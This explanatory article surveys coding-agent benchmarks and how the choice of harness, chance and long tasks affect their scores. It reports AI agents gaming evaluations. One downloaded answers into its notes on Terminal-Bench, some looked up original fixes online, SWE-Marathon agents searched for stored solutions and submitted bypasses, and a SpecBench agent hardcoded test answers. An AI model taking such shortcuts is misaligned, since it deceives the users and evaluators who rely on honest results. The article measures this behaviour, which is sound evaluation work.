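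The harness also mattered, mainly for the stronger models. Their results in the best and worst harnesses differed by up to a factor of six. GLM-5, for example, passed 57.0 turns in OpenCode and 15.1 in mini-SWE-agent, even though it had done no worse in mini-SWE-agent without feedback. The weaker models failed early in every harness. Some of the gap reflects faults in the harnesses rather than a lack of support. OpenHands raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and the error spoils the rest of the session. In a longer version of the experiment, with ten retries, this error ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 scenarios.

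Sobal and colleagues tested no closed frontier models because of the cost, which they estimate at about $13,600 for a single configuration with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $22,700 with GPT-5.5. Their finding that all models fail within five or six turns therefore covers only seven open-weight models released before the middle of 2026. Today's best models may last much longer without feedback, but we can't tell how much longer from this study.

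### Support that only a benchmark can give

Ordinary users can apply nearly all the techniques described so far, including compaction, progress files, loops and separate evaluators. Products such as Claude Code already include some of them. If these techniques raise a benchmark score, they should also help with real work of the same kind.

Feedback from the scoring tests is different because the tests contain the right answers. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed feedback isn't available in most settings. One of their sample reports lists two failures out of 171 tests. A user who had asked for a few changes would be unlikely to check 171 things after each one, and might not notice for weeks that the server accepts an empty field.

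In StaminaBench, even a pass gives the model information, because the next request arrives only when the server is completely correct. This rules out the hidden mistakes that can spoil later steps in real work.

Some cases fall in between. A company may have thorough tests for its existing software, which an agent can use to check that it hasn't broken anything, but those tests don't cover a feature that nobody has built yet. Someone who wants a copy of an existing program is better off, since the original can show the right behaviour, as GCC did for Carlini. User complaints also provide feedback, but they come later and miss more problems.

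When an agent gets feedback from the scoring tests, its score mostly measures how well it repairs mistakes that the tests have found. Long-horizon reliability, as defined at the start, also requires the agent to find mistakes itself. GLM-5 in OpenCode scores 57.0 turns with this feedback and 4.5 without it.

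## How much of a published score comes from the harness?

When researchers change the harness and keep the same model, the score moves by anywhere from about one percentage point to more than twenty. It makes no sense to credit the harness with a fixed share of a score, because a model without a harness couldn't edit files and would score zero on these benchmarks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses

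One of the largest gaps between harnesses comes from a public leaderboard. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine Terminal-Bench entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6. Scores ranged from 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. Terminus 2, a harness from the Terminal-Bench team, scored 62.9%. Gorinova and colleagues compare this spread to the difference between model generations.

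Every entry used the same model, so the model's ability can't explain the gap. But each team chooses whether and when to enter and which version of its harness to use, and it can tune the harness to the benchmark for as long as it likes beforehand. Anthropic builds Claude Code for everyday programming, while a small company has a good reason to work on its position in a public ranking. The 22-point gap may mostly show how much a harness can gain on Terminal-Bench when its makers focus on that benchmark.

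Some of ForgeCode's passes weren't legitimate either. Its agent starts each task by writing itself a file of notes. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the agent several times downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, and the team changed those scores to zero. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists the entry with Opus 4.6 at both 81.8% and 79.8%, and the rescoring may account for the difference. If so, the 22-point gap already includes the correction.

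Time limits can also produce large gaps between harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, but *Benchmarks as Software* reports that allowing more time for each task closed the gap. The agent could do the tasks in either harness, but it often ran out of time in Terminus 2. The eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0 should remove most differences of this kind.

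### Epoch AI's new harness

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness, along with the task environments and token limits. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly but gives no figure. The new harness is still a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools. After every step, it shows the model its remaining token budget. The limits are so high that agents reach them only when something has gone wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop.

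All three things changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the harness alone. An agent that no longer hits a token limit would score higher even with the same tools. Whatever the cause, a model that Epoch AI tested in January and again in March would seem to have improved even though the model itself hadn't changed. Epoch AI reran the most important models and by default plots only results from the new version.

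Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness on the same benchmark changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It calls the choice of harness the biggest influence on overall performance, but warns that adjusting the harness to each model risks optimising for the test.

### How large a difference chance can produce

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice usually passes a slightly different set of them, so two harnesses will rarely get identical scores even if they are equally good. Suppose each harness passes about half of 80 tasks, and we know only the two totals. The 95% interval for the difference then extends this far on either side:

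$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{80} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{80}} \approx 0.155$$

The margin of error on the difference between two harnesses' scores is about 15 points. If one harness scored 45% and the other 55%, the true difference could be zero or as much as 25 points.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the tasks, because one set of 80 may happen to be easier than another. Pairing removes that part. Both harnesses attempt the same 80 tasks, and we compare them task by task. A task that both pass or both fail gives no reason to prefer either one, so only the tasks with different outcomes count. If the outcomes differ on a share $f$ of $n$ tasks, and the harnesses are about equally good, the interval extends

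$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

on either side. If the outcomes were unrelated, they would differ on half the tasks, and this formula would give the same 15 points as before. In practice they differ much less often. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that swapping the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of hard tasks. With that figure, pairing cuts the interval roughly in half:

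| Number of tasks | Only the totals known | Same tasks, 13% with different outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | ±21 points | ±11 points |
| 80 | ±15 points | ±8 points |
| 445 | ±7 points | ±3 points |

Many advertised improvements are smaller than this. Liu and Han mention a company that promotes its harness with a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code. They also cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points.

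Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst of many entries. If the scores of nine equally good harnesses varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best would still beat the worst by about nine points on average. Three points is slightly more than the largest margin listed on the leaderboard for the Opus 4.6 entries. The Terminal-Bench gap is 22 points, so most of it must have another cause, but chance could easily explain the order of neighbouring entries.

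### Swapping the harness or just running it again

Liu and Han, both at Shandong University, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged as a baseline. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which engineers had estimated would take more than an hour each. Four of the models also attempted about 445 of the other tasks.

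The agents had no internet access. In early runs that allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the original fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Attempts that found the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. On a benchmark with open internet access, part of a harness's lead may therefore come from making answers easier to find.

On the hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was best overall. Each of the three came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied with the remaining one. On the larger set, those two differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, and the 90% interval for each model stayed within five points. They scored this closely even though Claude Code sends the model about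 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends only about 800.

OpenCode's results depended much more on the model. An earlier version of the study covered five models, and Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reported that the only clear effect on scores was a loss with OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. One likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that gets cut off at the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code had cut-off replies in 52 attempts, but it asked the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits this explanation but could still be chance.

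Then Liu and Han added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and OpenCode did better than mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. On the larger set, the model's scores in the two harnesses were less than two points apart. Someone who had tested only one of these models would have drawn a confident conclusion about OpenCode that was wrong for the other model.

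Results from the same model show that a single run can be misleading, even with hundreds of tasks. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference in that run alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

### An average that hides two opposite effects

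*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared harnesses made by the model's developer with deepagents, which works with models from different companies. Each agent attempted the same 80 private tasks twice.

| Model | Developer's harness | deepagents | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |

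The averages are close, but Arjmandi stresses that this doesn't show the harnesses are equivalent, since the intervals include differences of several points in either direction. The interval for GPT-5.5 is narrower because its two harnesses disagreed on only 20 pairs of runs, compared with 36 for Opus. The tasks also weren't a random sample, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two developers' agents had disagreed in an earlier trial of 256.

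For Opus 4.8, the small average hides two much larger differences. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these nearly cancel:

$$\frac{61 \times (-9.0) + 19 \times 23.7}{80} \approx -1.2$$

If contest problems had made up 28% of the tasks instead of 24%, the average difference would have been zero, and with a larger share Anthropic's harness would have scored higher. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and 19 tasks is a small sample (the interval for the contest problems runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points), so the pattern needs a new test. It didn't appear with GPT-5.5, because both harnesses solved every contest problem. Still, it shows how two benchmarks with different mixes of tasks could rank the same two harnesses in opposite orders without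 either being wrong.

How slow runs are scored matters about as much. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and scored whatever code the agent had written by then. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached this limit in 32 of 160 runs, and Anthropic's harness reached it in one. Eleven of deepagents' 32 unfinished runs still passed. An early plan for the study counted unfinished runs as failures. Under that rule, deepagents would have scored about 43% instead of 50%, and Anthropic's harness would have been nearly six points ahead.

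### Forty times the tokens?

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the harness made little difference to scores but a large difference to reported token use. The study ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark. Qwen scored 48%, 50% and 50% in the three harnesses, respectively. MiniMax scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

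That ratio is probably far too high. Goose's reported total with Qwen works out to about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or 700 to 800 for each of its 18 turns. A harness normally resends its instructions and the whole conversation with every call, which would take many more tokens, so Goose's total probably leaves out most of the repeated text. The same calculation for OpenCode gives about 26,000 tokens per turn. Vats and Golev list differences in how harnesses count tokens among the likely causes of the gap.

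Arjmandi ran into a similar problem. Only some harnesses include text the provider stored from earlier calls in their input token counts, and the study's software counted this text twice for deepagents. The first version of the paper put deepagents' cost per solved task at 2.6 times that of Anthropic's harness and 1.8 times that of OpenAI's. The corrected figures are 1.3 to 1.6 times Anthropic's and 1.2 times OpenAI's, but for Opus 4.8, missing records leave it unclear which harness costs more.

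Liu and Han's figures are more reliable because they priced each type of token separately. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. A heavier harness can cost less if it takes fewer steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps per task and mini-SWE-agent took 141, so mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more despite its short instructions. Dickson describes another comparison, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Arena, in which changing the harness again moved pass rates by only a few points but multiplied the cost.

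### Why both kinds of result can be right

The controlled comparisons used popular general-purpose harnesses and did not include ForgeCode, so they don't contradict its lead over Claude Code on Terminal-Bench. But they make it unlikely that a typical user would gain 20 points by switching between well-made harnesses, at least on tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified.

How well a harness fits the benchmark and the model can matter more than the quality of the harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness, using the same model, scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They cite another in which models trained on the runs of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a plain command-line harness, which may be an example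 of a good fit. But the SWE-bench Verified results for Claude Opus 5.5 show little advantage for Claude Code, where the model passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Because these effects depend on the combination, a comparison that changes only the harness can't show how general its result is. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied the model and the benchmark as well as the harness. The study ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. Before this study, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same harness, so most published comparisons of models were also comparisons of harnesses.

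On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Kapoor and colleagues used both SWE-agent, which has special commands for editing code, and a general-purpose harness that they also used on a science benchmark and a customer-service benchmark. This lets us check whether a harness that helps one model also helps another, and whether the general-purpose harness works well outside coding. But most of the harnesses were made for a single benchmark, so we can't tell how SWE-agent, for example, would do at booking flights.

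They also used software to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. One harness for the customer-service benchmark turned out to contain leaked test data, so they dropped its results. Someone looking only at the scores would have thought the harness was better.

Liu and Han cite *Agents' Last Exam* for a rough comparison of the harness's effect with the model's. On that benchmark, five harnesses with the same model scored within 4.9 points of each other, while twelve models in the same harness spread over 16.8 points. Twelve scores usually span a wider range than five, but not usually more than three times as wide. Most of those results come from single runs, so part of the 4.9 points is probably chance. The model also had the larger effect on the hard SWE-bench tasks, where changing it changed twice as many outcomes as changing the harness.

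### Would the differences stay small on long tasks?

Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from short tasks, such as those in SWE-bench Verified. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes, and Vats and Golev after 15. Every task also started from a clean copy of the project, so none of these comparisons tested whether a harness helps an agent remember why it made a decision several hours earlier.

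Even the 45 hardest tasks are a limited test of memory. Mini-SWE-agent can't shorten a long conversation, so an attempt ends when the context window is full. With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 11 of 45 attempts in one run. The model still passed 17 tasks, compared with 19 in Claude Code, because most of the 11 were tasks it also failed in the other harnesses. On a ten-hour job, nearly every attempt would fill the window, so the similar scores are very weak evidence of how the two harnesses would compare on such a job.

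In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) created this kind of pressure artificially by giving the agent a context window of only 20,480 tokens and eight minutes for each of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. When the harness shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work, the number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72. As Fan and colleagues also found, such support helps most when the window is small. A long task might fill a large window much as these tasks filled a small one, but the gains may not carry over to work that depends on the reasons for earlier decisions.

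Small differences between harnesses could also compound over many tasks. By the compounding formula, success rates of 95% and 97% on short tasks, a gap too small for most of these studies to detect, become 36% and 54% over 20 tasks in a row. Real differences may grow faster or more slowly than this. But in StaminaBench, GLM-5 with test feedback lasted almost four times as many turns in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent, which is a reason to expect larger harness effects when each task builds on the last.

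## How do agents do on work that builds on itself for hours or many rounds?

Agents fail more often than they succeed on most tests of this kind. But newer models have improved quickly, and some of the best-known low scores are out of date. The tests either have an agent keep extending its own code as new requirements arrive or have it work for hours on a single large project.

### Extending the same program up to seven times

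*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends that code to meet a new specification at each later one. StaminaBench is similar, but SlopCodeBench lets a run continue after a failure and never shows the agent its test results.

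In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files and simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. The specifications describe only what a user of the tool would see, so the agent has to design the program's internals itself. If it scatters Python-specific rules through the code at the first checkpoint, it will have to rewrite them at the second and again at the fifth. SWE-bench Pro's long lists of requirements often specify such design decisions in advance.

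Each checkpoint in SlopCodeBench starts a new session that has the files but none of the earlier conversation. The benchmark therefore tests whether the agent leaves code that an agent can extend without having seen that conversation. It doesn't test whether an agent can keep track of its reasons over a long session.

Orlanski and colleagues measure correctness in three ways. A checkpoint is strictly correct if the program passes every hidden test, including those from earlier checkpoints. It is correct in isolation if the program passes all the new tests, and core correct if the program passes the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows outright. Of the 15 models they ran, GPT-5.5 had the highest share of strictly correct checkpoints, at 14.8% (29 of 196). It got 28.1% correct in isolation and 66.8% core correct. No agent completed a whole problem without failing a test.

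That last result is not as bad as it sounds. By the compounding formula, an agent that passes 28% of checkpoints would complete a three-checkpoint problem about 2% of the time and an eight-checkpoint problem almost never, even if its code never became harder to extend. The tests are also hard from the start, because the agent has to work out edge cases that the specification doesn't state.

The change over the course of a problem is better evidence of decline. The core rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the published ratios imply that the rate in isolation fell from about 26% to about 7%. Neither rate counts the old tests again, so the fall isn't just one mistake lowering the score repeatedly.

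An old mistake can break a new feature because the new code builds on the old. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, Orlanski found that most solutions that seemed to pass depended on the state left by earlier checkpoints. But later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves, and an agent that crashes gets zero for every checkpoint it doesn't reach. To separate these causes of failure, one would have to give agents a correct program just before the last checkpoint and measure how often they pass it.

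There are few results for newer models. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has GPT-5.5 in first place at 14.29%, which is one checkpoint fewer than in the paper. Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) page reports a community test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints by the strict measure, more than twice GPT-5.5's rate. But that test covered only six problems, with one run per model, and those six may be easier than the rest. According to Clauday's *SlopCodeBench* summary, an earlier version of the benchmark had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, and the best agent passed 17.2% of them. GPT-5.5's lower score on the current, larger set therefore doesn't mean that models got worse.

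### Does messy code cause the failures?

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, they give each function $f$ a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}$$

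where $L$ is the number of lines and $C$ is the cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of branching points plus one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200, and so do the ten small ones together, so erosion is 0.5. If an agent adds ten branches and 44 lines to the large function, erosion rises to 0.64. If it instead puts the ten branches in two new 25-line functions, erosion falls to 0.43.

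Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the model repeated nearly the same code for each of seven command-line options.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion rose over the history of 53% of the projects. They also found that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but that comparison is weaker because a step is a checkpoint for the agents and the interval between two sampled versions for the projects, which aren't the same amount of work.

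It is less clear that erosion makes agents fail. When three models were given a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4's solve rate fell by 1.5 points, and GPT-5.3 Codex's stayed the same. Code that was cleaner by these measures didn't help agents get through three to eight checkpoints. It might help over fifty checkpoints, or when a person has to take over the program.

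EvoClaw, another benchmark from 2026, takes its requirements from the histories of real open-source projects. It has 98 milestones, and agents build on their own code from one to the next. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates fall from 80% when milestones are attempted separately to 38% when they are attempted in sequence. This is close to the comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks. But human developers had already chosen the architecture of these projects, so the agent inherits most of the big design decisions and has less opportunity to make bad ones.

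### Twenty projects of 40 to 400 hours

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 large projects that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours each. Agents have to write a C compiler, port Kubernetes to another programming language, build working copies of Slack and Excel, or train a small language model. Time limits range from two to ten hours. Most tasks include tests that the agent can use as it works, while stricter hidden checks determine the score. For some of the product copies, a separate agent also tests the finished application in a browser.

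Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, and none solved more than 30%. Desai (2026), in a conference talk about the benchmark, gave the best result as 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

The runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, but this is a poor measure of task length. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. Most of the rest were instructions and old tool results that the harness sent again with every call. A few very large runs also pull up the average. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, and the largest used 877 million. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5's median was 0.4 million tokens in the Terminus 2 harness and 4.8 million in the Codex harness.

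Runs that used more tokens didn't produce better work either. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs within each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth passed 8.3%.

The estimated human hours are a better guide to the size of the projects, but they don't show how much the steps depend on each other. A compiler probably needs a fairly long chain of dependent steps, because the part that generates machine code works on the output of the parts that read and analyse the program. A copy of a payment service may consist largely of separate functions that share a database. Desai and colleagues looked for projects that are hard to split into small jobs, but they don't report how many dependent steps the projects involve.

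### Why the long runs failed

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read failed runs from ten of the task families and assign each a main cause. After they removed infrastructure crashes and unclear cases, 526 failures remained.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The code didn't work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
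| Weak self-checking | 4.0% |

According to the paper's summary, failures often come from weak self-checking and early stopping, but these were the main cause of fewer than one failure in eight. Weak checking was much more common as a contributing cause, and GPT-5.5 found signs of it in 524 of the 526 runs. That count is less striking than it seems, because an agent that hands in broken code has by definition failed to catch the fault. Still, the finding is consistent with the ProgramBench runs, in which agents stopped after passing a narrow check of their own.

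Running out of time was the main cause of failure far more often than stopping early. The agents didn't know their time limits, so some of these failures may reflect bad pacing they couldn't avoid.

Many agents also got stuck. Long runs often contained ten or more identical tool calls in a row, and one contained 877. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as these repetitions got longer. In Terminus 2, the harness summarised older context in 71 scored runs. None of these passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. The repetition and the summaries may both be symptoms of failure rather than causes, because an agent that is already lost will repeat itself and fill its context window.

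### Newer models on SWE-Marathon

Agents now solve well over 30% of SWE-Marathon. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* model card reports scores of 42% for Kimi K3, 40% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a July 2026 version of the tasks that Moonshot adjusted for different graphics chips. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page reports 42.5% for GLM-5.3 on the revised version 1.1 and lists rival scores of about 48%.

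Better models account for only part of this rise. Opus 4.8 went from 26% to 40% with no change to the model, so the difference must come from the revised tasks, the setup or chance. GLM-5.2 also rose, from 13% on the original version to 19.4% on version 1.1, as SemiAnalysis also notes. Comparing models within version 1.1 gives better evidence of progress because the tasks are the same, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 there. Neither company's table includes GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current agents may do better.

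### How often agents looked for a shortcut

A long task gives an agent hours to find a way around the work. In 13.8% of the 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs, Desai and colleagues found at least one action that looked like attempted reward hacking, such as searching for the stored solution. In 10.2%, the agent submitted work with a clear bypass, such as using an existing program to do what the agent's own code was supposed to do. The benchmark's defences caught all of these, so none earned credit. The true rates may be higher, because the audit could find only shortcuts that left a trace.

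GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. Desai saw shortcut-seeking in 3 of 100 later runs with GLM-5.2, and none of it ended up in the submitted code.

Reward hacking makes the scores harder to interpret. A run that ends in a bypass gets zero, whether or not the agent could have done the work honestly. The zero is fair if the goal is a finished compiler, because the agent didn't deliver one. But a low score for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence of how long it can keep a project consistent than the same score would be for Opus 4.7, which almost always tried to do the real task.

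### A week and ten billion tokens

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, gives agents much more time than SWE-Marathon. Each attempt on its leaderboard can last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens. As on ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and compression tools. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees.

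Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they technically failed the task. Most gotree users would never notice, because the failed test covers a rarely used command for editing dates.

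This result seems hard to reconcile with SWE-Marathon, where the same model solved only 16% of the tasks, according to Floyd in *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon*. But one success on a chosen program doesn't establish a success rate, and the conditions differ. An existing program provides an exact standard for every output, as GCC did for Carlini's compiler. The agent also has enough time, whereas nearly a third of the SWE-Marathon failures were timeouts.

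Gotree may also have a fairly short chain of dependent steps. Once the shared parts exist, an agent can probably write many of the 40 commands one at a time, with little risk that a mistake in one will break another.

Models may also have memorised the original code, since the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on some with signs of it, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation, but it could still have helped.

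Agents haven't fully solved MirrorCode, even with its large budgets. A single run of one of its largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard now covers only the 15 medium and large programs, each rebuilt in two programming languages and attempted three times. The original paper included the small programs and allowed 1 billion tokens for all but the largest, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

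LongCLI-Bench, a set of long command-line programming tasks from 2026, scores individual steps as well as the finished task, which shows how close a failed run came to success. Agents fully passed fewer than 20% of its tasks, and most attempts stalled before they were 30% complete. These attempts would count the same in a pass rate alone as the gotree run that missed one test in 2,001. Because the agents stalled so early, many of the failures can't be due to errors building up slowly over a long run.

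### Features that work alone but not together

An agent that builds a large program one feature at a time can end up with parts that each pass their own tests but don't work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 tasks. The agent gets a specification, some starter code and visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features without adding new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets. The reference programs range from a data-format reader with about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

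In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows, and filter the groups. A hidden test combines all three in one query. Some agents wrote separate code for each operation, with no shared record of which columns existed after a join. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The visible tests did not detect that the agent had skipped the decision that all the later features depended on.

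Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, whichever of three outer loops the researchers used to keep it working. One was the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which repeatedly sends the agent back to the task. More rounds didn't reliably shrink the gap and sometimes widened it. A loop helps an agent fix the failures its tests catch, and here the visible tests caught none of the failures in how features worked together.

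The gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap's 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. A gap of 100 means that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$), and some large programs divide easily into largely independent parts.

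When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from features that didn't fit together or from missed edge cases. They call the whole gap reward hacking, but an agent that writes three working operations and fails to connect them has done poor work rather than avoided the task.

Agents did take shortcuts. In the compiler task, one agent's program stored the right answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer loop chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

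Letting the agent see tests that combine features did not reliably narrow the gap. It cut the gap from 35 points to 9 in the database task, but widened it by 25 points in the compiler task and made little difference in several others. Such tests seem to help when the agent could have connected the features but had no reason to, and much less when it doesn't know how.

Stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones. The study used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6, so the gaps for today's best models may be considerably smaller.

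### Do short-task rankings predict long-task results?

Short tests cost less than tests that run for hours, but Floyd argues that they hide the difference that matters most. His main example is GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, which he describes as close on short tasks, even though GLM-5.2 solved half as many SWE-Marathon tasks as Opus 4.8.

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.2, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, confirms the SWE-Marathon scores of 13% and 26%. On SWE-bench Pro, however, the two models were 7 points apart, which isn't very close. The card also gives scores for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1:

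| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE | SWE-Marathon, original version | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 58 | 26 | 75.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.1 | 46.2 | 13 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 70 | 12 | 72.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 18 | 1 | 30.5 |

These four models come in the same order on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Marathon, so in this small sample the short-task ranking was right. It was the size of the differences that changed, and compounding can explain much of that for Floyd's pair. If a SWE-Marathon task were like $k$ SWE-bench Pro tasks in a row, Opus 4.8's two scores would give

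$$k = \frac{\ln 0.26}{\ln 0.692} \approx 3.7$$

For GLM-5.2, the formula then gives $0.621^{3.7}$, or about 17%. With only 20 tasks, chance could easily explain the difference from the actual 13%. A large project isn't really a series of bug fixes, but the calculation shows that a model can go from trailing the leader by 7 points to scoring half as much without any special weakness on long work.

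The same calculation fails badly for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 was level with GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, so the formula predicts 14% for both on SWE-Marathon, but GPT-5.5 scored 12% and GLM-5.1 scored 1%. Part of the gap may come from the harness, because Desai and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 only in Terminus 2 but also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex. This pair still illustrates Floyd's point better than the one he chose. It also resembles the two models in Khanal and colleagues' study that tied on short tasks but differed by 20 points on the longest ones.

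GLM-5.1's weakness would have shown on DeepSWE, where it scored 18% and GPT-5.5 scored 70%. But GPT-5.5 also scored well above Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, and it solved fewer than half as many tasks as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon. GPT-5.5 often attempted reward hacking on SWE-Marathon, and those attempts all scored zero, which may explain some of the reversal. The SWE-Marathon score depends on both whether a model can do long work and whether it tries to cheat, and a short benchmark may measure neither.

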